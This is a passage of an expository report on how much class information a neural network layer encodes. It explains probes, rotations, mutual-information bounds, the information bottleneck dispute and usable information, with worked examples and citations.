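# Measuring how much class information a neural network layer encodes, and how the result depends on the basis

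## What does it mean for a layer to encode class information?

A neural network that classifies images processes them in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer, until the last layer produces a score for every class. A layer encodes class information when its numbers differ between classes, so that an observer who saw only those numbers could guess the input's class better than an observer who saw nothing. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, want to measure that advantage. The measurement depends heavily on what the observer is allowed to do with the numbers.

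### Layers, units and the activation matrix

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small example layer whose input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first neuron multiplies these numbers by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get about 0.67. It then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the result is still 0.67. Two more neurons do the same with their own weights and output 1.57 and 0. The layer's output is the list (0.67, 1.57, 0). Each position in the list is called a unit, and the number in that position is its activation.

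Image networks often use convolutional layers, where a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the entire map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, a study of whether image classifiers need units that favour particular classes, treat each feature map as one unit and average it over positions. In this report, a unit is likewise one averaged feature map in a convolutional layer, and one coordinate of the output in any other layer.

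Averaging each channel into one number greatly reduces the size of a layer's output. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list one early stage of the image network ResNet-50 as a 28 by 28 grid with 256 channels, which makes 200,704 numbers per image before averaging and 256 after. But the averages no longer record where in the image anything appeared. If two classes differed only in the arrangement of their parts, a classifier could tell them apart using the full maps but might not be able to using the averages. A score computed from the averages therefore measures only the class information that remains after averaging.

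Recording the layer's $N$ activations for each of $M$ inputs gives the activation matrix $A$, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout, as do most papers on comparing layers. Leavitt and Morcos use it in one appendix and its transpose in another, so it helps to check the matrix's shape before copying a formula.

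Each input also has a class label $Y$, which takes one of $C$ values. The entropy of $Y$ is the average uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the activations:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of inputs in class $c$. When the $C$ classes are balanced, the sum is $\log_2 C$ bits: 3.32 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 7.64 bits for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. In Alain and Bengio's example of a lion detector, the entropy is at most one bit. If only one photograph in ten contains a lion, it drops to 0.47 bits, because "no lion" is already a good guess. Entropy is a property of the labels and the dataset, and it limits how much information about the class any layer can encode.

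### Directions, bases and rotations

Each row of $A$ is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a list $w$ of $N$ weights, scaled to length one. The projection $Aw$ gives one number per input, which is how far the input lies along that direction. Reading a single unit is the special case where that unit has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

A basis is a full set of axes for describing the points. In the native basis, each axis corresponds to one unit. Rotating the activations means multiplying $A$ by an $N \times N$ matrix $Q$ that satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. The columns of $Q$ are the new axes. Such matrices also include reflections and reorderings of the units. Klabunde and colleagues point out that all of these matrices preserve the distances and angles between inputs.

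An example with two units can show what a rotation does. Three cat pictures give the activation pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), and three dog pictures give (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). The plotted pairs form two parallel diagonal rows, with the cats just above the dogs. In the first unit, a value of 1 means cat and a value of 4 means dog, but 2 and 3 occur in both classes, so the best guess from this unit alone is right two-thirds of the time. The unit provides a third of a bit of class information, out of the one bit available. The second unit alone provides the same amount.

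If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis runs along the rows of dots. Cats and dogs have exactly the same values on it, so that coordinate carries no class information. The other axis runs across the rows, with every cat at +0.71 and every dog at −0.71, so that coordinate alone carries the whole bit. The dots have not moved relative to each other, and multiplying by $Q^\top$ recovers the original coordinates. The pair of coordinates holds one bit both before and after the rotation, but the information in the best single coordinate rises from a third of a bit to one bit.

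Such a change need not affect the rest of the network either. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the output stays the same if the next layer's weights undergo the inverse transformation. This works for any invertible matrix, including ones that stretch some directions and squash others, so some researchers had concluded that measures for comparing layers should ignore all such changes. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that training is sensitive to stretching, and that a measure that ignores stretching gives the same result for every full-rank layer with at least as many units as there are examples. Neither objection applies to a measure that ignores only rotations.

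Rotating a layer's output preserves the information in it, but the computation that produced the output has preferred axes. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes its outputs. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) makes the general point that elementwise functions like ReLU depend on the coordinate system.

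### Probes, and why they need fresh inputs

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. Alain and Bengio, who compare probes to thermometers, use the linear kind. Given the activations $h$ for one input, their probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets to learn, and softmax turns the resulting scores into class probabilities that add up to one.

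Researchers fit a probe on some inputs and score it on others, because a probe can score perfectly on the inputs it was fitted to without finding any real regularity. If a layer has 1,000 units and the probe is fitted on only 500 inputs, it can reproduce any labelling of those inputs, even one chosen by coin tosses, unless some rows of $A$ are linear combinations of others. On new inputs, a probe fitted to coin-toss labels does no better than chance, so a score above chance is evidence of a real regularity. Layers this large relative to the data do occur in practice. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, and Alain and Bengio report a few million features in the early layers of the network Inception v3.

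The same precaution applies to anything else a researcher selects by its score. If a researcher picks the best of 512 units, or the best of all possible directions, its score will be partly due to luck, and the researcher needs to test it on new inputs to find out how much.

Even a properly measured held-out score has a narrow meaning, because it depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, makes this point and gives the example of a hypothetical score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it to.

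### Four questions behind one word

Someone who claims that a layer "encodes" the class may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Presence: do the activations contain class information at all, for an observer of unlimited skill?
2. Linear readability: can a linear classifier extract it?
3. Single-unit readability: can an observer get it from individual units, without mixing them first?
4. Use: does the network rely on it to produce its answer?

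The weakest requirement is that class information be present in the layer. Mutual information measures this as the average reduction in uncertainty about the class for an ideal observer, who can use the information whatever its format. Alain and Bengio illustrate the limits of this measure by showing a picture of a lion next to the raw hexadecimal code of an image file. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can readily recognize the lion only from the picture.

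Class information can be fully present in a layer without being linearly readable. In the two-unit example, if the cats were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the dogs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the two numbers together would still determine the class, because the signs match only for cats. But no straight line would separate the classes, and a linear classifier could get at most three of the four points right.

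*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75%, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is in this sense and which colour moves next, and that combination has the same crossed pattern as the rearranged cats and dogs. The network was therefore still tracking the board, even though linear probes for colour scored low.

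Single-unit readability is stricter than linear readability. In the original cat-and-dog example, a linear classifier is always right, while a classifier that reads a single unit is right two times in three. Researchers test for single-unit readability with probes that may read only $k$ units, down to $k = 1$, or with per-unit scores such as the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to the others. A classifier that thresholds one unit is a linear classifier with every other weight at zero, so success with one unit implies linear readability. Either implies that the information is present, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

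Reading class information from a layer cannot show whether the network uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested both reading and use on a 12-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also keeps a classification token, from which it takes its answer. Huang and Chang tested reading by fitting linear probes to predict the count from a single token. To test use, they copied tokens from a run on one picture into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

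In the final layers, probes on tokens that contained an object were over 90% accurate, but swapping those tokens changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but swapping an object token could change the prediction from 1 to 2. The architecture partly explains the final-layer result, because after the last layer only the classification token can affect the output. The middle-layer result is more interesting, but it comes from one trained model, synthetic pictures and 20 image pairs. A probe on one token will also miss a count that is spread over several tokens.

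Language models also don't always rely on the information that probes can decode from them. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Properties that probes could decode very well did not always matter much to the model's performance. But when Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's activations slightly in the direction a probe suggested, the model improved on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. A probe can therefore find information that the network uses, but it takes an intervention to confirm this. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that neuroscientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from much of the human visual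 system, but that only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

### Lower and upper bounds

If a probe can predict the class of fresh inputs from a layer, its performance gives a lower bound on the layer's class information, apart from sampling error, because the layer must contain at least the information the probe extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) expresses this bound in bits as the entropy of the label minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is its average penalty for the probabilities it gave. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and therefore gives a higher bound.

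A probe's failure proves much less than its success. Belinkov quotes early papers that took low probe accuracy as a sign that the information was absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also allows for the possibility that the probe was too weak, and the Othello case fits that explanation.

An upper bound has to come from a theorem, such as the rule that no layer supplies more than $H(Y)$, or from a search over every reader of some kind. If the search is incomplete, it can miss the best reader and give a maximum that is too low. In the original cat-and-dog example, suppose we rotate a direction from the first unit's axis to the second's and find the best single threshold along the way. Accuracy never exceeds two-thirds, so stopping there would give two-thirds as the maximum, although rotating another 45 degrees raises accuracy to 100%.

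Linear probes are partly protected against this because fitting one is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio observe. The optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and given enough time it finds the best fit to the fitting data. A search over rotations has no such guarantee. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation whose axes were most class-selective, with a limit of 3,500 steps. Some rotation achieves the value they found, so on the data used for the search it is a lower bound on the maximum, although they called it an upper bound. If the optimiser stopped early or settled on a lower local maximum, the true maximum is higher, and we can't tell from the reported value by how much.

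## Can the total class information in a layer be measured?

Measuring the total means measuring mutual information, whose ideal observer knows exactly how likely each class is given any pattern of activations. Write $H$ for the layer's activations on a randomly drawn input. The same letter with brackets after it, as in $H(Y)$, still means entropy (the clash is standard in this literature). The mutual information between class and activations is

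$$I(Y;H) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid H)$$

where the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid H)$ is the average uncertainty about the class that remains after the observer has seen the activations. This is where the third of a bit in the cat-and-dog example comes from: the first unit leaves a full bit of uncertainty for four of the six pictures and none for the other two, so two-thirds of a bit remains on average.

Nobody can evaluate this formula directly for a real layer, because nobody knows the true class probabilities for every possible list of activations. But we can bound the answer from above and below, and for class labels the bounds can be tight.

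### Upper bounds

The limit of $H(Y)$, or 3.32 bits for ten balanced classes, follows from the formula, because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative.

The other general upper bound is the data processing inequality, which applies when each layer receives its input only from the layer before. Suppose layer $H_1$ feeds layer $H_2$. An observer of $H_1$ can compute $H_2$, and so can do anything that an observer of $H_2$ can do. To prove this, we split the information in the two layers together in two ways:

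$$I(Y;H_1,H_2) = I(Y;H_1) + I(Y;H_2\mid H_1) = I(Y;H_2) + I(Y;H_1\mid H_2)$$

The term $I(Y;H_2\mid H_1)$ is zero, because $H_2$ adds nothing for someone who already has $H_1$. The term $I(Y;H_1\mid H_2)$ is zero or more. It follows that $I(Y;H_1) \ge I(Y;H_2)$. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, apply this to a whole network with input $X$, $k$ hidden layers and output $\hat Y$:

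$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;H_1) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;H_k) \ge I(Y;\hat Y)$$

The inequality is easy to misapply. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have shortcuts that carry activations around a group of layers, so a later layer can hold information that a layer inside the group lacks. Averaged feature maps cause a similar problem. Each layer passes its full maps to the next, not their averages, so the averages in a later layer can hold more class information than those in an earlier one. For example, a later channel might respond to an eye above a mouth, an arrangement the earlier averages may not capture.

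### Lower bounds from a classifier

The cross-entropy bound of Pimentel and colleagues works for any classifier that turns activations into class probabilities $q(y\mid h)$. They derive it by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y\mid H)\right] = H(Y\mid H) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid H)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid H)\big)\right]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra penalty for using the probabilities $q$ when the true ones are $p$. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y\mid H)$, and

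$$I(Y;H) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

With ten balanced classes, a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits means the layer holds at least 3.32 − 0.9 = 2.42 bits of class information. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If the 0.9 were in nats, the bound would be 2.02 bits.

Many papers report accuracy and no cross-entropy. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, converts an error rate into bits. Imagine that we know the classifier's guess and want to find out the true class. We first ask whether the guess was right. If the classifier errs with probability $e$, the answer is worth at most

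$$H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. If the guess was wrong, $C-1$ classes remain, and telling them apart takes at most $\log_2(C-1)$ bits. This second step is needed only a fraction $e$ of the time, so

$$H(Y\mid H) \le H_b(e) + e\log_2(C-1)$$

At 80% accuracy on ten balanced classes, the right-hand side is 0.72 + 0.2 × 3.17 = 1.36 bits, so the layer holds at least 1.97 bits of class information.

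Either bound can be the better one. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time with near certainty, but gives the true class a probability of one in a million whenever it is wrong. Its cross-entropy is then about 4 bits, so the first bound is negative and therefore useless, while Fano's inequality still gives 1.97 bits. A table of which classes the classifier confuses with each other can give a better bound still, because Fano's inequality allows for errors spread evenly over the nine other classes. If the classes form five pairs and every error falls within a pair, the same 80% accuracy gives 2.60 bits.

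In a plain chain of layers, a lower bound on the class information in one layer also applies to every earlier layer, so the network's test accuracy gives a lower bound for all of them. If a ten-class network is right 95% of the time, its output has at least 2.88 bits of class information by Fano's inequality, and so does the full output of every hidden layer. No layer can have more than 3.32 bits. For an accurate classifier, these bounds are close enough to answer most of the question without training a probe, although the averaged units still need their own probe.

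### Variational estimators and the number of samples

General-purpose tools for estimating mutual information often work by searching for the function that gives the highest lower bound. These are variational estimators. A well-known one uses a bound by Donsker and Varadhan, in which a function $T(y,h)$, often called a critic, scores how well a label and a list of activations go together:

$$I(Y;H) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

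The Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, trains a neural network as the critic, to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show that training a linear probe does the same kind of thing. Their critic is the score that a linear layer gives to class $y$, and they train it with InfoNCE, a close relative of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which for this critic amounts to ordinary probe training with softmax and cross-entropy. We can check the connection by taking a probe whose class probabilities are proportional to $p(y)e^{T(y,h)}$. Its lower bound, in nats, is

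$$H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy} = \mathbb{E}[T(Y,H)] - \mathbb{E}_{H}\Big[\ln \sum_y p(y)\,e^{T(y,H)}\Big]$$

The Donsker–Varadhan formula takes the logarithm after averaging over $H$, which makes the subtracted term at least as large as the probe's. For the same critic, the probe's bound is therefore at least as high, so with class labels there is little reason to prefer the more elaborate Donsker–Varadhan estimator.

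The argument doesn't require a linear probe. Choi and colleagues also used the rest of the network as the probe and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued to train those later layers on the probing task. They tried this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, using a task with 76 spoken words. The linear probe's estimate was highest in the middle layers. Fine-tuning always gave a higher estimate than the linear probe, and a probe with one hidden layer gave one in between. Choi and colleagues conclude that the word information was already present before the middle layers, where it became easier for a linear probe to read. That probably explains most of the rise in the linear probe's estimate. But they averaged each layer's activations over time before probing, and a later layer's average can contain more word information than an earlier layer's without violating the data processing inequality,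 so part of the rise could be real.

A more general problem is the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method computes a lower bound from $N$ samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the data look like, it will almost never report more than $2\ln N + 5$ nats. If a sample contains no repeats among its rarer items, those items could have come from an enormous population or from one of only about $N^2$ items, and we can't tell which from the sample. A reliable lower bound has to allow for the smaller population.

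This limit hardly matters for class labels. At $N = 50$, the smallest sample the theorem covers, it is 12.8 nats, while labels with ten classes carry at most 2.3 nats and labels with a thousand classes at most 6.9. The limit matters for $I(X;H)$, the information a layer holds about the input, which can be far larger. In a synthetic test by McAllester and Stratos with a true value of 106 nats, MINE gave an estimate of 35. Estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them gave 104, though with no guarantee about whether the estimate was too high or too low. For class labels, we know $H(Y)$ from the label frequencies, so we only need to estimate one cross-entropy, and the direction of the error is guaranteed again.

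Their paper also gives the margin of error for that cross-entropy. If the probe never assigns a class a probability below one in a thousand, 10,000 fresh inputs are enough to estimate its cross-entropy to within 0.14 bits with 95% confidence. The lower bound of 2.42 bits from the earlier example would drop to 2.28 bits.

### Why the exact value says so little

If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations are in principle enough to identify the input, and therefore contain all the information the input has about the class. In that case $I(Y;H) = I(Y;X)$, whether or not the network is trained.

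This is normal in many networks. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the inputs in a dataset stay distinct for almost all choices of weights. This holds even when a layer has fewer units than the one before, because arbitrarily small differences in activations are enough to keep inputs distinct. ReLU can lose information by setting negative numbers to zero, but two photographs will rarely produce the same activation on every unit of a wide layer.

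Goldfeld and colleagues checked how close a practical network comes to this, using a convolutional tanh network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They recorded only whether each unit was positive. Even so, the entropy of the resulting patterns stayed close to $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training, so almost all of the 10,000 images had unique patterns.

If we could read a single tanh unit with unlimited precision, even one with random weights would assign 10,000 different numbers to 10,000 different images, and a table listing the class for each number would recover every label. The table would work just as well if the labels were random, and it wouldn't help classify a new image. A probe fitted to too few inputs has the same problem. On a fixed dataset, the exact mutual information between activations and labels can therefore reach its maximum even if there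 is no regularity for a probe to find.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers argued for years about how mutual information changes during training, but much of the argument was about changes that could not have occurred in the true mutual information.

Attempts to measure the total class information in a layer began with the information bottleneck, a theory by Tishby and colleagues that a good representation keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point in an "information plane", with its information about the input on one axis and its information about the label on the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then followed these points through training in small tanh networks with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and a yes-or-no label. They estimated the information by dividing each unit's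 range into 30 equal bins and treating activations in the same bin as identical.

They saw two phases in training. In the first, which lasted a few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, which was much longer and which they called compression, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They also believed that compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting.

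In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result and then changed the activation function to ReLU. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They traced the compression to the way tanh interacts with the bins. As training increases the weight of a tanh unit with one input, more of its activations move close to −1 or 1, until nearly all of them fall in the two outermost bins. The binned activation then carries only about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations spread over more bins as the weight grows.

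Saxe and colleagues found evidence against the rest of the theory too. When they trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, the networks compressed just as much. They also found tanh networks that compressed while overfitting, and linear networks that generalised well without compressing.

Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that in a tanh network with 4,096 distinct inputs, the true information about the input is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Their estimates settled at that value when they made the bins small enough. By the same reasoning, the true information about the label never changed either. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had set it at about 0.99 bits, so even the low label information they reported for deep layers before training was an artifact of the binning.

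The binned estimates had been tracking how closely inputs of the same class cluster together. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this by adding a small amount of random noise to every unit, both during and after training. Noise blurs together activations that are closer than its own scale, so mutual information begins to depend on how far apart the inputs are. In these noisy networks, mutual information fell when inputs of the same class moved closer together, and the binned estimates followed the same pattern. The original networks had therefore clustered their inputs without losing information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in linear and leaky-ReLU networks, which have no flat regions, so the explanation by Saxe and colleagues was incomplete. A penalty on the weights removed almost all the compression from a noisy tanh network while its test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%, which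 is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression makes networks generalise.

Adding noise changes the network, but for small amounts of noise the change seems harmless, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also argues. Goldfeld and colleagues' digit classifier made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimation took a lot of computation even for tiny networks. In one case their theorem called for four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that more made no difference.

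The larger difficulty is that the answer depends on the noise or bins researchers choose. If we double every activation in a layer and halve the weights that read it, the network computes the same function, but noise of a fixed size is now half as large relative to the activations. Saxe and colleagues make this objection with a family of linear networks. Bins also follow the unit axes, so rotating the activations can change a binned estimate even though it can't change the true value.

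Later studies continued to disagree, as one would expect if their results depended on how they measured information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) again found compression, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both phases in a ReLU network trained on MNIST. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), which used noisy layers, found no clear large-scale compression phase. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen showed that the choice of bins alone could make the results support or contradict the theory.

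### The same information in a more readable form

If training doesn't add class information to a deterministic network, it must be improving something else. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, provide a useful way to see what. They study networks with slightly noisy units and show that minimising cross-entropy sets two tasks: to maximise the class information in the last layer before the decision, and to make the decision layer's probabilities match what that layer implies. In symbols, the average penalty beyond what the input's own ambiguity makes unavoidable is

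$$\big[I(Y;X) - I(Y;H)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid H)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid H)\big)\right]$$

With noise, training can reduce both terms. Their theory predicts that it does so partly by stretching the space of activations near the boundaries between classes, where noise does the most damage. Without noise, and with every input distinct, the first term is zero from the start, so training can reduce only the second. Earlier layers can then help only by rearranging the information into a form the decision layer can use.

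Pimentel and colleagues had gone further, using the same fact to doubt whether probing makes sense as a scientific enterprise. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that these lists are never exactly the same for different sentences. One could then recover the sentence from BERT's output, so the output would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. They also argued that researchers who do probe should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

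The argument is correct, and it also applies to images. No layer of an image classifier contains more information about the class than the pixels do. But people train a network because the class is hard to extract from the pixels, and mutual information doesn't measure that difficulty, as with the lion's hexadecimal code. Pimentel and colleagues themselves called for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

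*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) replaces the ideal observer with one that starts out ignorant and learns from a limited number of labelled examples. It measures how much the representation improves this observer's predictions. Under this measure, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so BERT's processing can make more information available than the original sentence did. The measure can also be negative. With very few examples, BERT's many dimensions led the observer to overfit and predict worse than it would have from the label frequencies alone.

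As the number of examples grows, the information an observer gains approaches the full mutual information if its hypotheses include the true relationship between activations and classes. Otherwise, it approaches usable information, the amount available to a restricted family of readers. A linear probe's hypotheses usually don't include the true relationship, so its score can stay well below the layer's total even with unlimited data.

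## What does a linear probe's score show?

A linear probe's score shows how much of a layer's class information a linear classifier can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information for any family of predictors. This definition explains why a probe's score can rise from one layer to the next even though the layer's mutual information with the class can't.

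### Usable information

Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of readers. Each reader $f$ takes a list of activations and returns a probability for every class. It can also receive nothing, written $\varnothing$, and then it returns one fixed set of probabilities. The usable information is the best average log loss without the activations minus the best with them:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[H](Y)\right]$$

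Here inf means the lowest value that readers in the family can reach or approach. The family must allow readers to ignore the activations, so the result is never negative. A linear probe ignores them when $W$ is zero, and its offsets $b$ can then match the class frequencies, so the first term is $H(Y)$. For linear probes, usable information is therefore the cross-entropy bound on mutual information for the best possible probe. If the family contains every reader, usable information equals mutual information.

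Usable information can differ sharply from accuracy. In the rearranged pictures, cats are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dogs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A line can classify three of the four correctly, but the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives every picture a 50% chance of being a cat. Any other linear probe raises the loss on some pictures by more than it lowers it on the others. The linear usable information is therefore zero.

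We now add a layer with two ReLU units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. This layer maps the cats to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both dogs to (0, 0). The two outputs sum to 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog, so the linear usable information is now one bit. The mutual information is one bit both before and after the new layer.

The data processing inequality doesn't hold for linear usable information because its proof assumes that a reader of the first layer can compute the second, and a linear reader can't compute a ReLU. A purely linear layer never raises linear usable information, since two linear maps in a row make one linear map that the reader could have applied itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

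### How the score changes with depth

This apparent conflict with the data processing inequality led Alain and Bengio to linear probes. They probed a ResNet-50 already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using the average of each channel after each of its 16 blocks of layers. The probe's error on validation images was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%.

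Later probes had more inputs, because the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 through the network, but this doesn't explain most of the improvement. The error changed by only one percentage point at two of the three places where the number of channels doubled, and it fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

By Fano's inequality, the first and last probe errors imply at least 0.3 and 6.0 bits of class information, respectively. But each block computes its output only from the previous block's output, so the first block's full feature maps must also hold at least 6.0 bits. A linear probe on the averages of those maps could not recover most of that information.

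Training doesn't directly reward this steady improvement, because the loss depends only on the final classification. Alain and Bengio describe linear separability in the middle layers as a by-product. Separability also doesn't always increase with depth. It peaked in the middle layers of Choi and colleagues' speech model.

### The dispute over which readers to allow

Linear probes are easiest to justify at the end of a network. The last step of a typical classifier is linear, so a linear probe on the layer before it measures how well that step could separate the classes. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear computations, which may use information that a linear probe misses.

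One small text classifier, set as a puzzle for students, is an unusually clear example of a network encoding information that a linear probe misses. It answers eight yes-or-no questions about a sentence, such as whether it mentions food or a country. On a hidden layer of 64 units, linear probes for seven of the answers had an AUROC of at least 0.995. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the country question, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.987.

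The network used the same direction to encode whether a sentence was about food and whether it mentioned a country. Sentences about food lay towards one end and sentences without food towards the other, while sentences that mentioned a country lay near zero. Squaring the position along that direction was enough to predict whether a sentence mentioned a country, with an AUROC of 0.976.

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, which is the right choice for bounding mutual information. But a good enough probe should score nearly the same on every layer that keeps its inputs distinct, so its score is useless for comparing those layers.

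Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, accept that probing makes sense only if the probe is limited in some way. They propose giving the probe the same architecture as the network component that reads the layer, so that the limit comes from the network itself. They tested this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on every other word. They trained new attention heads to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

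For English sentences and the language model BERT, these probes extracted up to 28.0 bits, about 90% of the roughly 31.2 bits that a deep network could extract. The true share is lower if the deep network also missed something. A more constrained probe, modelled on earlier work, recovered only 23 bits. But BERT's own attention heads, with their trained weights, did not produce anything closely resembling a syntax tree. The probes therefore measured what an attention head could extract, which may be much more than BERT's heads actually extract.

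Under this principle, researchers should use a linear probe on the last hidden layer of an image classifier. The choice of probe is less clear for earlier layers, because the next layer outputs further hidden units instead of class probabilities, so the researcher has to decide how many later layers to include in the probe. Choi and colleagues effectively included all of them when they fine-tuned the rest of the network.

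A reasonable compromise is to report the scores of both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. If the nonlinear probe does much better on fresh inputs, the layer contains information that the linear probe can't use. It is less safe to conclude that this information is the property of interest, because a flexible probe may also succeed by memorising something else.

### Control tasks with random labels

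Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for such memorising. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb throughout the training and test data.

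A probe can do well on the control task by recognising each word and remembering its tag. This would not work if each individual input had its own random label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to the class selectivity index, which describes a unit.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore poor evidence that the layer encodes grammar nonlinearly. The nonlinear probe also made different errors, often labelling singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining separate cues for "plural"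 and "name" into its own category.

Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that there is no real difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it, since the probe can only learn from information that is there. They suggested asking how much the representation adds to some simpler function of itself, such as the identity of the word:

$$I(Y;H) - I(Y;c(H))$$

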